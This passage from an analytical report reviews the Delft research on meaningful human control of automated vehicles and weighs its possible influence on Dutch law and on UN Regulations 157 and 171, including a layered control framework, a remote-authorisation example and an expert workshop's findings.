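The Dutch experiments law allows tests on public roads with no driver in the vehicle, as long as a human can supervise from elsewhere. Parliament passed it in 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The text of the law cannot be based on the project's results, because the government had drafted the bill before the theoretical paper on tracking and tracing came out in February 2018. The team presented its first case study, on truck platoons, in November 2018, and published the scale of reasons, the count of driving tasks and the evaluation cascade in 2019.

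The results could still have helped officials apply the law, for example when setting conditions for a particular test. Santoni de Sio's white paper is more likely to have influenced the law's text, because he wrote it for the Dutch road authority in 2016 and discussed both remotely supervised pods and special test zones. But it predates the project. He also took the idea of test zones from Japan, so a similarity between his advice and the law would not show that lawmakers got the idea from him.

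The project's outreach list, TU Delft's *Dissemination*, ends in early 2020. It includes a talk at an event of the vehicle authority RDW in December 2018, a lecture and a presentation at the licensing body CBR's driving-skills day in October 2019, and a lecture at a TU Delft networking lunch in the European Parliament that December. Two other people presented the consequences for driver training and testing at an international congress in Tbilisi. The list includes no meeting with a UN body and no work on the Dutch law.

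The team's ideas could plausibly have reached the UN through the RDW, whose experts take part in the international work on vehicle rules. Some of those experts could have heard about tracking and tracing at a talk in Bunnik, but the talk is not evidence that they took either idea to Geneva. Santoni de Sio and colleagues name no UN document, meeting or official. Establishing influence would require something like a proposal from the Dutch delegation that uses the team's analysis, or an official's account of how a requirement came about.

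### Humans, vehicles and infrastructure

After the project ended, Simeon Calvert continued to write for regulators. He worked with Stig Johnsen of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Ashwin George of Delft to extend the scale of reasons from people to vehicles and roads. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (2024), they first looked at how other kinds of transport had introduced automation.

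In their comparison, automation has worked better where change was gradual and the surroundings were simple. Aviation has introduced automation step by step, with its pilots involved, and reports incidents systematically. In 2018 there were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities, and they know of no major accident caused mainly by automation failure. These trains run on closed tracks, often with doors between the platform and the train, and control-room staff monitor them.

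Remotely operated aircraft have a worse record. Calvert and colleagues report an accident rate about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, which they attribute mainly to badly designed controls and displays. They recommend control centres as a backup for automated cars, but these figures suggest that a centre can add problems as well as solve them.

The resulting framework has three layers. Each contains reasons and "system control components", Calvert and colleagues' term for the people or devices that act on those reasons. Both the reasons and the components range from distal to proximal.

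| Layer | Reasons | People or devices that act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Values and norms, then plans, then momentary intentions | Society, designers, policy-makers and police, then drivers and passengers |
| Vehicles | Legislation and the operational design domain, then the goals and limits in the software | Driving software and messages from outside, then driver assistance and displays |
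| Infrastructure | Road design and ratings of how well a road supports automation, then the settings of traffic systems and the state of the road | Traffic centres and messages to vehicles, then signals, signs and road markings |

To examine tracking, one follows a human reason down into the other two layers. If a car's sensors work badly at dusk, for example, the wish not to hurt anybody becomes a limit in the car's operational design domain, such as driving only in sufficient daylight, and a law can forbid using the car outside that domain. To examine tracing, one asks which people put the reason there and check that it still has an effect.

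The framework corrects an imbalance, because much of the program's work concentrated on the driver and the car. A road authority that lets lane markings fade can also weaken control over every automated car on that road. Calvert and colleagues concede that the exact place of some components on the scale is open to discussion, but say that it is not critical. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, however, a reason's place on the scale decided which reason should prevail. The new framework maps the people and devices involved but does not settle conflicts between them.

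### How rules and vehicles change

The map is static, so Calvert and colleagues added a process diagram. It has a vehicle controlled by software, a driver or both at the centre, with designers, government, society, other traffic and outside controllers such as a traffic centre around it. Arrows show how one influences another.

Control can improve in two main ways. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the software learns from experience on the road. In "explicit distal updating", somebody outside the vehicle makes a deliberate change, such as a software update, a new law or a training course.

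They illustrate the second way with video games. From the end of 2020, Tesla let people play games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing. The American road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into more than half a million cars in late 2021, and within a week Tesla locked the games while the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving, reported itself and recalled them. In the diagram, public pressure reached Tesla through the regulator, while Mercedes-Benz responded directly to what it had learned.

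This distinction is useful to regulators because the direct route depends on a company's willingness to look for problems. The diagram doesn't show when to rely on that route. Calvert and colleagues also admit that removing the games did not solve the larger problem, since drivers with little to do will find other distractions.

Calvert and colleagues are less convincing on learning from experience. They argue that a driver who became distracted and nearly crashed might learn something about the car and their own limits, and they count this as an increase in meaningful human control. The driver may well be safer afterwards, but a regulator should not treat near-crashes as a method of instruction when lessons could teach the same thing. Calvert and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which drivers who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full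 attention as those with special training.

Designers, in their view, should make the software's reasons resemble human reasons and add a safety buffer, which they write as *b*:

Reasons of the software → human reasons + *b*

The buffer might be extra time for a handover or a question the passenger must answer before the car acts. This is sensible advice, but the formula adds little to it. Extra seconds and a confirmation question have no common unit, and neither can be added to a reason. An engineer would still have to work out how many seconds a particular driver needs.

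### The stuck car

*Automated Vehicles*, a short white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George based on the chapter, gives an example of control from outside the vehicle. Double-parked cars block an automated car's lane, and the car can get past only by crossing the solid centre line, which its safety settings forbid. A traffic management centre can then permit it to cross the line in that situation, "with due regard for safety".

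The car follows the rule until a person judges that there is good reason for an exception. This fits the theory well and resembles the remote authorisation that the expert group described in 2020. It is also safer than letting the software cross a solid line without approval, because the person can consider things that nobody programmed into the car, such as a school that is about to let out.

The example leaves out details that determine whether the centre really has control. The operator must be able to see past the parked cars, know how fast the car will complete the manoeuvre, and understand that they will have to answer for the result. The car must also be able to stop by itself if a cyclist appears five seconds after the operator has approved the manoeuvre. An operator who approves 40 such requests an hour from a blurred picture would have something close to the token control that Article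 36 wanted to exclude when it coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

Another difficulty is that crossing a solid line to pass a delivery van saves time, and the expert group did not accept efficiency as a reason to break a traffic rule. One could answer that a car stuck in the road is itself a danger, or that lawmakers never meant a solid line to trap traffic indefinitely. The best remedy is probably the group's first option, changing the rule so that the operator can legally pass a long-standing obstruction under stated conditions and no longer needs to make an exception.

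### An exercise for finding gaps

Calvert and colleagues want governments to lead a joint exercise with carmakers, drivers' organisations and other groups:

1. List the human reasons that matter in traffic now and in one, two, five or more years, and check which of them policy documents state openly. Name the people and organisations who should act on them.
2. Do the same for vehicles and infrastructure. List the operational design domains, laws, driving systems and road facilities that exist or will exist.
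3. Draw the lines of tracking and tracing. Check whether each reason has a place in the vehicles and on the roads, and who supervises it.
4. Work through scenarios in which something goes wrong. Ask who would be morally responsible and how to reduce the risk.

The exercise can reveal that people care about something no policy mentions, that a policy has no counterpart in law or in a vehicle's design domain, or that no control system follows an existing law. For the stuck car, the group might find that everybody accepts the need to pass an obstruction but the law gives the traffic centre no power to permit it, or that the centre has that power but no staff on duty at night.

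The white paper's exercise is the most practical tool to come out of the program's theory, because people can use it without scoring anyone out of five. As with most checklists, its users mainly find the gaps they can imagine, so it matters a great deal who takes part. Uber's developers, for example, had not planned for people crossing the road between junctions, although its operators had encountered them. The white paper reports no trial of the exercise.

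It suggests that governments could require carmakers and road authorities to produce action plans on meaningful human control, which investigators could use after a crash to find out what went wrong. In the chapter, Calvert and colleagues go further and urge governments to consider mandatory checks for any development in automated driving, along with an enforceable action plan for every carmaker. They set no standard by which an inspector could judge a plan inadequate, so a company could meet the duty with a well-written document and change nothing in its cars.

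The chapter also contains the best evidence of how little regulators had adopted two years after the synthesis. Calvert, one of the program's own engineers, and colleagues ask whether carmakers and regulators follow meaningful human control and answer, "Well, no, not explicitly and certainly not exclusively." They find that many existing measures agree with it and many do not.

### What eleven experts found missing

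Calvert and Arkady Zgonnikov then invited 11 people from universities, research institutes, industry and government to a workshop in Delft. They describe the results in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025). The participants broadly agreed on eight problems but did not rank them.

Several of these, such as overtrust and loss of practice, repeat what the program had found about drivers. The participants added that drivers sometimes don't know which mode the car is in, and that carmakers exaggerate what their systems can do and know too little about traffic and driver training. They also thought many vehicles lacked a backup for when the human fails, which is a serious fault when the design relies on the human to take over from the automation.

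They also expected automated cars to cause unfamiliar accidents. A car that follows every rule and hesitates where a human driver would go may get hit from behind. The public may not accept new kinds of crashes, even if automated cars reduce the total number. In 2020 the expert group had taken a firmer position, that each new model or software update should cause no more physical harm than conventional driving and should not put any group of road users, such as cyclists, at greater risk.

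The participants complained that policies are vague, that regulators interpret them differently, and that there is no clear legal guidance on how to build in or assess meaningful human control. They also distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility, as the team had done in its work on platoons. Competition, particularly in China and the United States, adds pressure to sell higher levels of automation before the rules are ready.

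The workshop produced three proposals. Governments, manufacturers and researchers should form "learning communities", preferably around one use such as trucking or public transport. Drivers should be assessed repeatedly as their cars change, perhaps through short training modules and simulators. And authorities should certify vehicles continuously, checking every software update that affects how they behave.

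Continuous certification is the strongest of the three proposals. An update can change overnight how a car brakes, so approval of last year's version is little evidence that this year's is safe. Continuous assessment of drivers is harder to defend. It could correct false beliefs about a car, but no course will enable someone to take over in 1.5 seconds, and the driving examiners had doubted that everyone could learn to monitor at all. A government that starts with drivers also risks holding them responsible for a problem that designers are better placed to solve.

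Calvert and Zgonnikov conclude that authorities can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately. In the Netherlands, neither the RDW nor the CBR decides whether a particular kind of driver can safely supervise a particular car. Joint tests with ordinary licence holders would be one way to find this out.

The authors acknowledge that these problems can be seen without the theory. They believe it helps to find solutions and covers the human, technical and social side better than any other approach, but they don't compare it with any other approach in detail. They also write that a level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times, which the SAE scale requires only up to level 2. Regulators need to keep the distinction between levels 2 and 3, since a level 2 car has to keep its driver attentive throughout, while a level 3 car has to regain the driver's attention when the driver must take over.

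### The approval rules

The UN's vehicle rules already contain much of what the Delft researchers asked for, though in different terms. Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. In a planned handover, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop, compared with 1.5 seconds in the team's roadworks case. The expert group finished its manuscript in June 2020 too, so its report cannot have shaped the original regulation.

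Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers the driver control assistance systems in level 2 cars. The car must check whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop safely if the driver does not respond. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had proposed a similar stop in 2019 as a way for the car to track the driver's plan to arrive safely. Manufacturers must also inform drivers about the system's limits and may not mislead them about its capabilities, which supports the first half of tracing.

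These similarities do not show that the program influenced the regulation. The NTSB had called for better ways of detecting inattention in 2017, and engineers had their own reasons to make a car stop when its driver falls asleep. UN vehicle regulations do not normally cite academic research, so the lack of a citation would prove little.

The regulation also keeps the arrangement that the program criticised most, in which the driver is responsible for a car that somebody else designed to do most of the driving. Better monitoring makes this fairer, because the car now checks whether the driver is watching. But a camera that tracks where drivers are looking cannot establish whether they understand what the car is about to do.

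The UN has drawn up separate rules on automated driving systems for vehicles that need no supervising driver. These rules focus on the manufacturer rather than the driver. The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, document a case that the system is safe, and keep monitoring it on the road. These duties support tracing because they give an inspector named processes and decisions to examine. They would support it better if the manufacturer also had to identify people who understand the system and have the power to withdraw it, as the expert group recommended. For tracking, the safety case covers the most important reason, not hurting anybody, but it does not have to settle how a car should weigh a passenger's hurry against a cyclist's comfort.

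The RDW faces the question again with Tesla's supervised driving system. The system still relies on a driver, so approval would mean that it meets the legal requirements for keeping the driver involved. Approval would not establish meaningful human control in the Delft sense. To test for the complacency that Suryana found among some Tesla drivers, an authority would have to follow ordinary owners for months after approval, because drivers may become less attentive over time.
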